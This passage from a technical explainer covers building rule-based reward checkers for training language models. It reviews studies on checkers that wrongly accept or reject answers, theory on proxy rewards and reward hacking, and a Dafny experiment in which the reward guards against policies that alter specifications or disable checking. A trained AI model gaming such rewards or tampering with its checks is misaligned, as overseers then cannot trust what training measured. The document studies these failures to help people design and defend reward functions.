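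For reinforcement learning, a team could store the facts about each request before training. The facts about the response would still need a model call for every rollout, because the responses don't exist before training. Those calls would use much of the compute that a live judge needs. Where the task allows it, the team can save compute by requiring the policy to put the important value in a fixed place, as maths training does when it requires the final answer in a box.

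### Improving a draft with labelled mistakes

Unlike the drafters described so far, *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a large set of answers already labelled good or bad to guide a search. A language model first writes several small sets of Python functions. The system runs each set on the labelled answers and collects its false acceptances and false rejections. One model call identifies the loopholes and the overly strict checks, and another writes up to three revised sets. The search repeats this 20 times.

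To choose which set to revise next, it gives each one a priority:

priority = F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility

F1 is a standard accuracy measure that combines the share of accepted answers that are good with the share of good answers that the rules accept. The exploration term favours sets that the search has seldom revised, and the β term penalises long sets. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. This condition stops the search from favouring rules that accept everything. The coefficients α, β and γ are tuning parameters. The final sets contained between one and six functions.

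The labels often made a large difference. With GPT-5.4 as the drafter, F1 on a set of function-calling tasks rose from 30.1 for the first draft to 85.1 after the search. The search brought no improvement with Claude Haiku 4.5 on programming tasks.

These scores were measured on the same answers that guided the search, all written by GPT-4.1. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the function-calling rules to answers from a Gemini model, F1 was 49.7, the same as for the first draft. Many other rule sets transferred better, but the result is a reason for caution in reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers move away from those the team labelled. The researchers suggest using the functions as a training reward but did not test this. The functions also rely on a language model to extract fields from each answer, so the finished set is not fully frozen code.

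### Four rules for a late parcel

The shop can write four of its five wishes as short Python functions:

```python
import re

DAY = r"today|tomorrow|(mon|tues|wednes|thurs|fri|satur|sun)day"
MONTH = r"(jan|feb|mar|apr|may|jun|jul|aug|sep|oct|nov|dec)[a-z]*"
DATE = (r"\b(" + DAY
        + r"|\d{1,2}(st|nd|rd|th)? " + MONTH
        + r"|" + MONTH + r" \d{1,2}"
        + r"|(with)?in (\d+|a|two|three) (day|week)s?)\b")

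def short_enough(reply):
    return len(reply.split()) < 120

def quotes_order(reply, order_number):
    pattern = r"(?<!\w)" + re.escape(order_number) + r"(?!\w)"
    return re.search(pattern, reply) is not None

def apologises(reply):
    pattern = r"\b(sorry|apologi[sz]e|apologies)\b"
    return re.search(pattern, reply, re.I) is not None

def no_date(reply):
    return re.search(DATE, reply, re.I) is None
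```

The first function splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces. The second searches for the customer's order number and checks that it isn't part of a longer number. The third accepts a few common words of apology.

The ban on delivery dates takes the most code but is the least reliable rule. It misses "by the weekend", and it rejects "your parcel was due on Monday", which is not a promise. Small details matter in such patterns. If the rule allowed more than two digits before a month, it would treat "order 48213 may be delayed" as a date in May.

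The fifth wish, that the reply says nothing untrue, is different because a function that sees only the reply and the order number can't check it. Suppose two customers each receive the sentence "Your parcel has left our warehouse," and it is true for only one of them. Neither the reply nor the order number shows which one, so the function has no basis for scoring the two replies differently. A better drafter or a longer list of patterns wouldn't supply the missing information.

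If the shop also passes in its order record, code can check some claims. It could reject "has left our warehouse" unless the record shows that the parcel has shipped. It would need a list of the ways a reply might phrase that claim, and it still couldn't check claims the record doesn't cover, such as that the courier is on strike. The shop could narrow the problem by having the policy choose the parcel's status from a fixed list and comparing that choice with the record. Otherwise, the shop has to leave truthfulness out of the reward and measure it separately.

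### Weights and all-or-nothing checks

If the shop simply adds up points, success on one rule can make up for failure on another. With equal weights, an empty reply would get half marks, because it is short and contains no date. It therefore makes sense to treat prohibitions as gates, which set the reward to zero when a reply breaks them, and to give points only for things the reply has to do:

```python
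def reward(reply, order_number):
    if not (short_enough(reply) and no_date(reply)):
        return 0.0
    return (0.5 * quotes_order(reply, order_number)
            + 0.5 * apologises(reply))
```

An empty reply now scores zero, but "Sorry, 48213" still gets full marks because none of the five wishes requires the reply to be helpful.

Gates can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If only 5% of replies pass, about 66% of groups of eight will contain no passing reply, and all the advantages in those groups will be zero. A team can sample replies before training and replace a gate with points if too few pass.

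Yu and colleagues combine the two methods. Their drafter marks each requirement as essential or additional and gives it a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is a weighted sum, but it falls to zero if the answer fails one essential requirement or only partly meets two, so extra detail cannot make up for a wrong answer.

They also stretch the scores within each group, because text comparison often gives nearly the same score to answers with one mistake and answers with ten. If three answers score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 on a requirement, all above the threshold, the stretched scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This gives the policy a clearer signal, but the gate uses the stretched scores and counts a requirement with a score of 0.5 as only partly met. An answer that scores 0.92 on two essential requirements and comes last in its group on both therefore gets no reward.

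Weights have less influence if the update divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an apology is worth 0.1, half the replies in a group apologise, and all the replies score the same on everything else. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the apology were worth 0.5. Weng and colleagues leave out the division for this kind of reason and multiply the difference from the mean by a fixed 6. In a side experiment, the policy improved faster that way.

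### How much the code contributed

Weng and colleagues combine their three scores, each between 0 and 1, as follows:

R = (rubric + code + α × global) / (2 + α)

The code score is the share of a prompt's checks that the answer passes. The rubric score uses criteria that GPT-5 wrote before training. A live judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and the rubric score is the weighted average of these marks. The global score is the judge's overall rating of the answer. If a prompt has no checks, the code score is left out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

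During training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, so the code's share of the reward grows from a third to a half. The researchers expected the overall rating to be most useful early on, when answers still differ widely in quality. For a prompt with two checks, failing one lowers the reward by 0.17 at the start and 0.25 at the end. Failing a check doesn't block the rest of the reward, so a well-written answer can still earn a good reward after breaking an explicit instruction.

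They trained four policies with this reward and tested them on five benchmarks. IFEval and IFBench measure whether a model follows explicit instructions. The other three cover writing and general requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Policy | Five-benchmark average, before | After | IFEval, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.3 | 39.8 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 60.1 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
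| GLM-4.7-Flash | 63.9 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 65.4 | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Three non-expert annotators also compared 150 pairs of answers from the first policy without knowing which came from the trained version. By majority vote, they preferred the trained version in 50.7% of pairs and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties.

The researchers retrained the first policy with parts of the reward removed and everything else the same, to find out which part was responsible.

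| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The judge's scores account for most of the improvement. The code score added 3.5 points on IFEval, 2.0 on IFBench and 0.9 on WritingBench. The larger gains on the instruction-following tests are to be expected, because those tests contain the same sort of constraints that the checkers cover. The researchers did not train a policy on the code score alone, because the checkers cover only surface constraints. Their results therefore support adding frozen rules to a judge but don't show how the rules would perform without one.

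The code made the reward steadier. The researchers took 100 prompts with explicit constraints and scored the same 16 answers to each prompt ten times. An answer's advantage switched between positive and negative in 18.6% of cases without the code and 11.8% with it. The share of cases in which the top-ranked answer met every constraint rose from 48.0% to 69.5%. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the checkers used in the reward also decided whether an answer met the constraints.

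Keeping the judge increased the time per training step from 313 seconds with a purely rule-based reward to 563 seconds. Scoring answers while the policy was still generating others cut this to 449 seconds, and a faster judge cut it to 337.

### Freezing a version

A team should store the functions with everything else that affects a score: the weights, the formula, each prompt's target values and the version of Python. It should also record which model drafted the rules and with what instructions, so it can trace a mistake to its source. Weng and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-5 to write their rubrics, and training no longer depended on that model once the rubrics existed.

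Reward Engine keeps each version of its rules in a package with the records needed to rerun it. The rules change only between rounds of work, so any gain within a round must come from better output rather than from a change in the rules. Reward Engine suggests using the package for reinforcement learning but does not test this. Some of the package's checks are model judgements.

Even with the files locked, the same answer can get different scores. The falling α changes the reward from one step to the next, and stretching scores within a group makes each score depend on the other answers. A check that times out on a busy machine may pass on an idle one. A rule that uses today's date can give a different result the next day. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka avoid this by giving the drafter a short list of permitted Python modules that excludes those for dates and random numbers. Scoring a few hundred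 stored answers at the start and end of a run would show whether their scores had changed.

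## Valid answers that the rules reject

The shop's apology rule accepts a reply if it contains "sorry", "apologise" or "apologies". A reply that opens with "We regret the delay to order 48213" contains none of these, so it gets half the reward it would get with "sorry" in it. "Please accept our apology" fails too, because the rule includes only the plural.

Most language models would recognise both sentences as apologies if asked. Writing the rule is harder because the drafter has to think of every acceptable wording in advance. It usually misses some, and the rule then wrongly rejects answers that use them.

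The shop can tolerate this false rejection because the policy will soon learn to write "sorry", and customers lose nothing. False rejections do more harm when the rejected answers are better than the accepted ones, or when the policy rarely produces anything that passes.

### Judging answers and listing them

Chen and colleagues measured how much better models are at judging answers than at specifying them. They used four tasks with an independent record of the right answers, so no model had to grade another.

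| Task | Judging | Specifying | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Does this word contain "th"? | List every word among these 15 that does | A program that checks the letters |
| Numbers | Is this number prime? | List every prime among these numbers | Arithmetic |
| Code | Does this program do what its description asks? | Write tests for such a program | An existing, much more thorough set of tests |
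| Synonyms | Can this word have this meaning? | List every word that can | WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning |

In the word and number tasks, the model sees all the candidates and doesn't have to think of any itself. The researchers scored both skills with F1. For a list, this is

F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries listed + entries that belong on the list)

If five of the 15 words qualify and the model lists four words, three of them correct, F1 is 6/9, or 0.67.

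These are the word-task results for four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, answering without step-by-step reasoning:

| Parameters | Judging each word | Listing the words | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 |
| 72 billion | 0.769 | 0.483 | not tested |

Larger models did better at both judging and listing, but a 24-fold increase in size narrowed the gap between the two only from 0.34 to 0.29. In the number task, the same models scored 0.94 to 1.00 when judging but only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing.

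Some of the gap comes from having to write out a list. Of the words the smallest model listed, 42% weren't among the 15 candidates. When the researchers had the models mark every word true or false instead, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 but stayed at least 0.23 below the scores for judging. The researchers also tested whether instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, had taught the models to stop too early, and found that it hadn't. A 7-billion-parameter model without that training listed too many words, 8.5 on average when about 4.9 belonged, and scored no better.

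The last column of the table shows the results when the models wrote a Python function for the same rule and a computer applied it to the list. Even the smallest model was nearly perfect. This is encouraging for frozen rules, because a drafter also writes functions and so might avoid the whole problem.

However, the prompt in this test already contained the rule, such as "ends with the letter 's'", and the model only had to restate it in Python. The shop's limit of 120 words can be restated in the same way, but "the reply apologises" doesn't define which strings of characters count as an apology. The drafter has to supply a list of phrases, and putting the list inside a function doesn't make it more complete.

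### Tests that reject working programs

Tests for a computer program are closer to what most drafters have to write, because the drafter must work out from a description in ordinary language what a correct program would do. Chen and colleagues used HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems. They collected 2,464 programs written by two Qwen models, 1,560 of them correct, and ran them through test suites. Language models, including those two, had written the suites from the problem descriptions alone.

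The four Qwen models judged whether a program was correct with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct programs. Larger models didn't consistently write better suites on this measure, with acceptance rates of 33%, 19%, 29% and 42% from the smallest model to the largest. The suites did reject 94 to 98% of the wrong programs, but a high rate is easy to reach when a suite rejects most programs, correct or not.

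Of the 164 test suites written by the 14-billion-parameter model, 115 ran properly but rejected the benchmark's own reference solution because they expected the wrong result, not because tests were missing. Another 15 crashed, and 34 accepted the solution. One problem, for example, is to write a function that separates groups of parentheses. The model's suite rejected the reference solution for not raising an error on malformed input, although the problem description doesn't mention such input.

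A better prompt helps somewhat. With the best of four prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model's test suites accepted 51% of correct programs, up from 29%.

People also write rules that are too narrow. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. When rule-based checkers accepted a maths answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58% of correct answers. Checkers usually reject correct answers because of differences in notation, format or language.

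Program tests usually err by accepting faulty programs, not by rejecting valid ones. But when language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. A team therefore can't assume that tests drafted by a language model will err in the same way as tests written by people.

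A 2024 study by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found that models were better at writing test assertions than at telling which assertions were correct, which seems to contradict the gap between judging and specifying. Chen and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible, because writing one correct assertion is much easier than covering everything a correct program may do. This seems plausible, but the models also judged different things, assertions in one study and whole programs in the other.

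### When reasoning helps

The models in these tests answered in one pass. Chen and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with reasoning off and then with it on at a low setting. The table shows the difference in F1 between judging and specifying.

| Task | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing words | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
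| Listing words | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

Reasoning nearly eliminates the gap in the word task because the model can apply the stated rule to each word before it writes the list. Programming problems have no such rule, but with reasoning, Claude's suites still accepted 79% of correct programs, up from 49%. GPT-5.1's suites accepted 32%, down from 39%, though this drop may be chance because the programming part used only 80 problems.

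Drafting happens once, so a team can easily afford to turn reasoning on. It just can't rely on reasoning to make the rules complete.

### Reviewers overlook what is missing

A second model, or a person, could review the draft. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two wrong words to some lists of synonyms and removing two correct words from others, then asking models to repair the lists.

| Reviewer | Wrong words found | Missing words found | Unneeded additions per correct list |
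|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller reviewers found wrong words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest reviewer found more of the missing words but also proposed far more words that didn't belong.

GPT-5.1 looked more balanced only when false alarms were ignored. On word lists where it could see all 15 candidates, it caught 94% of the wrong inclusions and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a detection rate of 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be chance. On synonyms, it proposed additions to complete lists more often than it found the missing words in incomplete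 ones.

A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page and question it, but to notice an omission, they have to think of the missing answer, which the drafter failed to do. Even a reviewer who judges individual answers perfectly can only judge the ones that somebody names. Repeated reviews therefore tend to remove wrong entries but leave omissions in place.

Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance in a system that produced school exercises. An automatic grader counted 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions in the system's answer keys. This evidence is weak because, on this type of exercise, the grader repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts when it graded the same items again.

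Having the model check its own work didn't help either. The researchers sampled ten lists, pooled them and had the same model judge every entry. The pooled lists still contained at most 55% of the correct answers. After the model filtered them, F1 was 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 for a single list.

All three expressions in the shop's apology rule are genuine apologies, so a reviewer would find nothing to object to. Reading 50 real replies from the shop's staff would be more useful, because some would probably say "regret" or "apology", which the rule omits.

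If a rule lists the phrases that let an answer pass, as the apology rule does, a missing phrase causes false rejections. The date rule lists phrases that must not appear, so a missing phrase such as "by the weekend" causes false acceptances. Reviewers are likely to overlook both.

### What an incomplete key costs in training

Chen and colleagues then used model-written answer keys as rewards. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote each key once, before training. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter policy whenever its answer appeared in the key, without a judge. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a reference key, kept everything else the same, and repeated each pair of runs with six random seeds.

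In the number task, the policy had to name a whole number that fit a description, such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5". A program can compute every valid answer, so the reference key is complete. In the synonym task, the policy had to give one word for a definition, and the reference key came from WordNet.

| Task | Valid answers in the model's key | Accuracy before training | After training on the model's key | After training on the reference key |
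|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 92.6% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| Synonyms | 50.7% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |

Runs with the model-written key scored lower than runs with the reference key, by 1.9 percentage points in the number task and 18.5 in the synonym task. The reference key run scored higher in all six pairs in both tasks, though in the number task the difference ranged from 0.1 to 3.2 points.

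The 1.9 points are the more trustworthy figure. They are also probably avoidable, because the drafter had to list the valid numbers. If it had instead written a function for each description, as in the word task, its key might have been almost perfect.

The 18.5-point gap is uncertain because WordNet, which graded the test, leaves out some real synonyms, so some answers counted as wrong were right. This grading also favours the policy trained on WordNet. If 70% of the unlisted answers from the policy trained on the model's key were correct, but only 10% of those from the other policy, the gap would almost disappear. Chen and colleagues had nobody check those answers by hand, so the true gap is unknown.

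False acceptances contributed more to the loss than false rejections did. The model's key left out about half the valid synonyms, but only about 12% of the trained policy's correct answers went unrewarded, because the policy mostly used common words that the key contained. Before training, about 26% of the answers rewarded under the model's key were wrong by WordNet's standard. After training, the figure was still 18%, compared with 4% for the policy trained on the reference key.

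The problem also affected stronger policies. Four other policies, trained with the same two keys and three seeds each, lost between 23 and 32 points. Measured against WordNet, the largest, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 74.0% before training to 70.1% after training on the model's key.

### Checkers for longer tasks

Most real uses of a model are very different from listing words and numbers. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents write programs that check other agents' work. The agent writing the checker gets the same instructions and software environment as an agent doing the task, but no reference solution. It can run its own tests before submitting the checker.

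The benchmark has 222 tasks, drawn from six existing benchmarks after an audit had removed 45 others with faulty checkers. The researchers ran each submitted checker on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all, of which 1,566 were valid and 3,427 invalid. The valid ones include different wordings and different ways of doing the same task. A checker's score is

score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

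A checker that accepts everything scores 0, as does one that rejects everything. A perfect one scores 100.

The researchers ran 19 models in the same agent software. GPT-6-astra scored highest, at 62.1, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0 and Kimi K3 at 53.4. Claude scored 66.2 in Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the best result for any combination of model and software.

Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21 to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid ones. The averages over all 19 models differ widely by type of task:

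| What the checker examines | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which functions an agent called, and with what values | 95 | 79% | 86% |
| What an agent did in a simulated bank, shop or similar setting, or the resulting data | 80 | 28% | 85% |
| A change to a large software project | 47 | 40% | 91% |

When checkers only have to compare function names and values, they do fairly well, and eight of the 19 models accepted valid solutions more reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Checkers do far worse when a task allows many ways to reach the same result.

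Models are improving quickly. GPT-5.1 scored 22.2 and GPT-6-astra scored 62.1 when run in the same software. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its score by only +0.5 in one setup and −1.3 in another, partly because the agent often used up its limited program runs at the high setting before it had finished testing.

### Checkers that reject everything

The average acceptance rate for valid solutions is 64%, but most checkers accept all of them and many of the rest accept none. In detailed records for nine models, Yin and colleagues found that 88 to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that had rejected every solution to their task, valid or not.

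They also examined a separate batch of checkers written by GPT-6-astra. In one setup, 75 of its 222 checkers rejected everything. On average, the 222 checkers accepted 64% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones, so the other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones. If a team removes the checkers that reject everything, the remaining ones accept invalid solutions more often than they reject valid ones.

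The test suites in the programming study split in much the same way. Most rejected the reference solution, but the Qwen suites that accepted it rejected only about 5% or less of the other correct programs.

This makes the problem easier to handle than the averages suggest. Testing a checker on one solution known to be correct will catch it if it rejects everything. Such a checker wastes compute but doesn't teach the policy anything wrong, because group-relative learning ignores a group in which every answer scores zero. The few checkers that reject only some valid solutions are more troublesome, because they steer the policy towards whatever passes.

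### The missing credit-card query

A single omission made one of GPT-6-astra's checkers reject every valid solution. In the task, which is set in a simulated bank, an agent must submit a credit-card application that a customer has requested and record a closure reason. The tools the agent may use include a read-only query that looks up the customer's past disputes.

The checker was supposed to catch agents that made unrelated changes to the bank's records. GPT-6-astra implemented this as an allowlist, so the checker rejected any solution that used a tool not on the list. The allowlist omitted the dispute query, although the public list of tools included it. All nine valid solutions in the hidden tests used this query. The checker classed it as an unsupported change and rejected all nine without running any of them in the simulated bank.

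GPT-6-astra's own tests couldn't have revealed the mistake, because its example of a correct solution didn't use the dispute query either. The test on that example also failed for an unrelated reason. The agent had used up its allowed program runs, so the checker couldn't replay the solution. GPT-6-astra submitted the checker anyway and acknowledged that it hadn't finished testing it on correct solutions.

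The requirement applied only to changes, but the rule restricted all tools. A rule that ignored read-only queries, or compared the bank's final records with the expected ones, would have matched the requirement better and needed a shorter list.

Yin and colleagues traced similar mistakes in 16 checkers by GPT-6-astra:

- A shop task involved an order with three office items: a keyboard, an office chair and headphones. The checker recognised office items from a list of words that included "headset" but not "headphones". It counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.
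- A task in the web framework Django required a bug fix. The checker rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes, and so rejected all four valid fixes.

Eight of the 16 checkers had never passed a correct solution during their author's tests. The other eight had been tested only on solutions that the faulty condition allowed. For example, the agent that wrote the Django checker tested it with a fix in a different file, got the expected result and stopped. More tests of that kind would not have revealed the fault. The researchers picked these 16 cases to explain failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each mistake is.

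In the Django task, the extra strictness brought no measurable benefit. Another checker written by the same model protected only the test files and accepted all four valid fixes. Both checkers rejected all ten invalid fixes.

### Which tasks suit rules written in advance

Together, the two studies suggest that frozen rules work best when the owner can state the requirement briefly and exactly. The drafter then only has to translate it into code, which even a small model does almost perfectly. Examples include the shop's word limit and order number, a required format, and a value in a known field.

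When valid answers can take many forms, the shop can sometimes change the task to fit the rule. For example, it could add an instruction to the prompt to use the word "sorry". Rejecting a reply without that word would then be correct, because the reply would break an explicit instruction. This works for an apology because the exact wording matters little. It would be a bad solution for a story or medical advice, where restricting the form could rule out the best answers.

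Rules can also check for definite errors without describing a good answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such checks are often easy to write even when full correctness is hard to verify, because they only test conditions that every correct answer must meet. The credit-card checker failed because a correct solution could use a tool that wasn't on its list. A team can test each rule by trying to write a good answer that breaks it. The shop's date rule fails this test because it rejects replies that merely mention when the parcel was due.

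Rules that check the route to a result work poorly on tasks with many valid routes. Checking only the final result avoids some false rejections, but the drafter still has to identify the correct result. In one shop task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the correct exchange itself and stored the resulting records for comparison, and its checker accepted all nine valid solutions. In another setup, where it couldn't run the exchange, the same model wrote a checker that accepted none of them.

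## Bad answers that the rules reward

A checker that accepts bad answers can go unnoticed for a whole run, because the reward climbs as the policy learns to write more of them, and training appears to be working. A checker that rejects good answers is fairly easy to notice, because the reward stays low.

Such false acceptances come from missing requirements, or from rules that measure an outward sign of quality instead of the quality itself. The shop could easily have both problems. A date check that looks only for a day and a month passes "You placed your order on 3 May", which gives no delivery date. No rule mentions refunds, so "Sorry about order 48213. We have refunded you in full" earns full marks even if the shop has refunded nothing.

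The invented refund earns no more than an honest reply with the same apology and order number, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards it. It may still appear by chance, and nothing corrects it if it does. A missing requirement does more damage when ignoring it helps the policy score higher on something else.

### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of neglect becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising that score.

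Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the limit on resources is that their squares can add up to at most 100. The result is easier to see with two attributes, revenue and well-being, and a proxy that counts only revenue:

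true value = revenue + well-being, where revenue² + well-being² ≤ 100

Suppose the system starts with revenue at 2 and well-being at 9.8, then raises revenue to its maximum while giving up as little well-being as possible.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

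The proxy improves at every step. The true value also improves at first, so early results would give the designers good reason to trust the proxy. After the halfway point, the true value falls, and it ends below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the value gained from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.05 for well-being, so moving resources from well-being to revenue adds value. When revenue reaches 9, the sensitivities are 0.06 and 0.11, and the same move reduces value. The system keeps moving resources to revenue anyway, because the proxy does not include well-being.

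Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, and get a higher score. The process would therefore not have settled.

Ending at the minimum sometimes loses little true value. If revenue were worth five times as much as well-being, the final state would have a true value of 50, and the best possible state only about 51. In the table, the loss is also limited because well-being can't go below zero. The second theorem covers unlimited losses, and it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Under that condition, the final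 true value can be as low as you like if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed, as frozen rules do by definition, and that the machine eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum, although real training runs often stop earlier. Finally, it assumes that the proxy keeps rising with every attribute it counts. A rule that awards half a point for an apology doesn't fit this assumption, because a second apology earns nothing and the policy gains nothing by sacrificing anything else for it. Rules that reward each additional citation or word come much closer to meeting it. It is therefore wise to prefer rules with a ceiling that a good answer can reach without giving up anything else.

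One of the paper's solutions is for the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires somebody to know which attributes to hold. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is at best a crude substitute, because it discourages good and bad changes alike.

The other remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change. In the example, revenue is the right thing to count only until it reaches 7.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the currently most sensitive attributes improves the true value for small enough steps, so a person who keeps updating the proxy can make a series of such improvements. This guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off immediately.

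### When a proxy counts as hackable

Leaving something out doesn't always make a proxy unsafe, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the average under another. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

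J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score but lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and training on the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but it can't raise its proxy score by doing something the owner likes less.

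This safety depends on the robot making the same choice every time. Suppose it can act at random, and compare two policies under the proxy that omits only the kitchen. One always cleans only the attic. The other always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kitchen always, attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

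The proxy now gives the worse policy the higher score. The main theorem generalises this. If a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those whose actions are almost predictable. Language models sample their words at random, so the theorem applies to them.

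Useful unhackable proxies exist for a fixed, finite list of policies if the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they visit each situation and take each action. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that ranks one above the other can only match the true reward's ranking or reverse it. Skalse and colleagues stated the existence result a little too broadly, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it.

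The theorem implies that almost every practical set of rules is hackable, including good ones, so it doesn't help a team choose between two drafts. It also doesn't show how large the loss would be or whether training would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition includes cases that nobody needs to worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because a robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on that reward and very well on human values, but training for clean dishes won't produce that robot.

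A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is closer to what a team wants to know. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition allows an imperfect proxy if training on it leaves the model no worse than before. The recommendation system above would fail this test because its true reward falls from 11.8 to 10.

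### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Formal verification ought to be the best case for frozen rules. In the programming language Dafny, a program comes with a specification, a mathematical statement of what it must do, and a checker proves whether the program satisfies it on every possible input. The checker can't miss an unusual input the way a set of tests can, but its result still depends on what the specification requires.

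In a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used the checker as a reward. The tasks were ordinary programming exercises from an existing benchmark, Vericoding, translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification and an empty function for the policy to fill in. Tan wrote the reward function but didn't design the specifications to be exploitable, so the experiment is a better guide to accidental errors than one with a deliberately bad rule.

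The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote eight programs for each of 618 training prompts. A program earned 1 if the checker proved it correct, 0.1 if it compiled but the proof failed, and 0 otherwise. Tan had anticipated some cheating, so the reward function compared the specification in each answer with the original and gave 0 to any program that altered the specification or used a command to turn the checking off.

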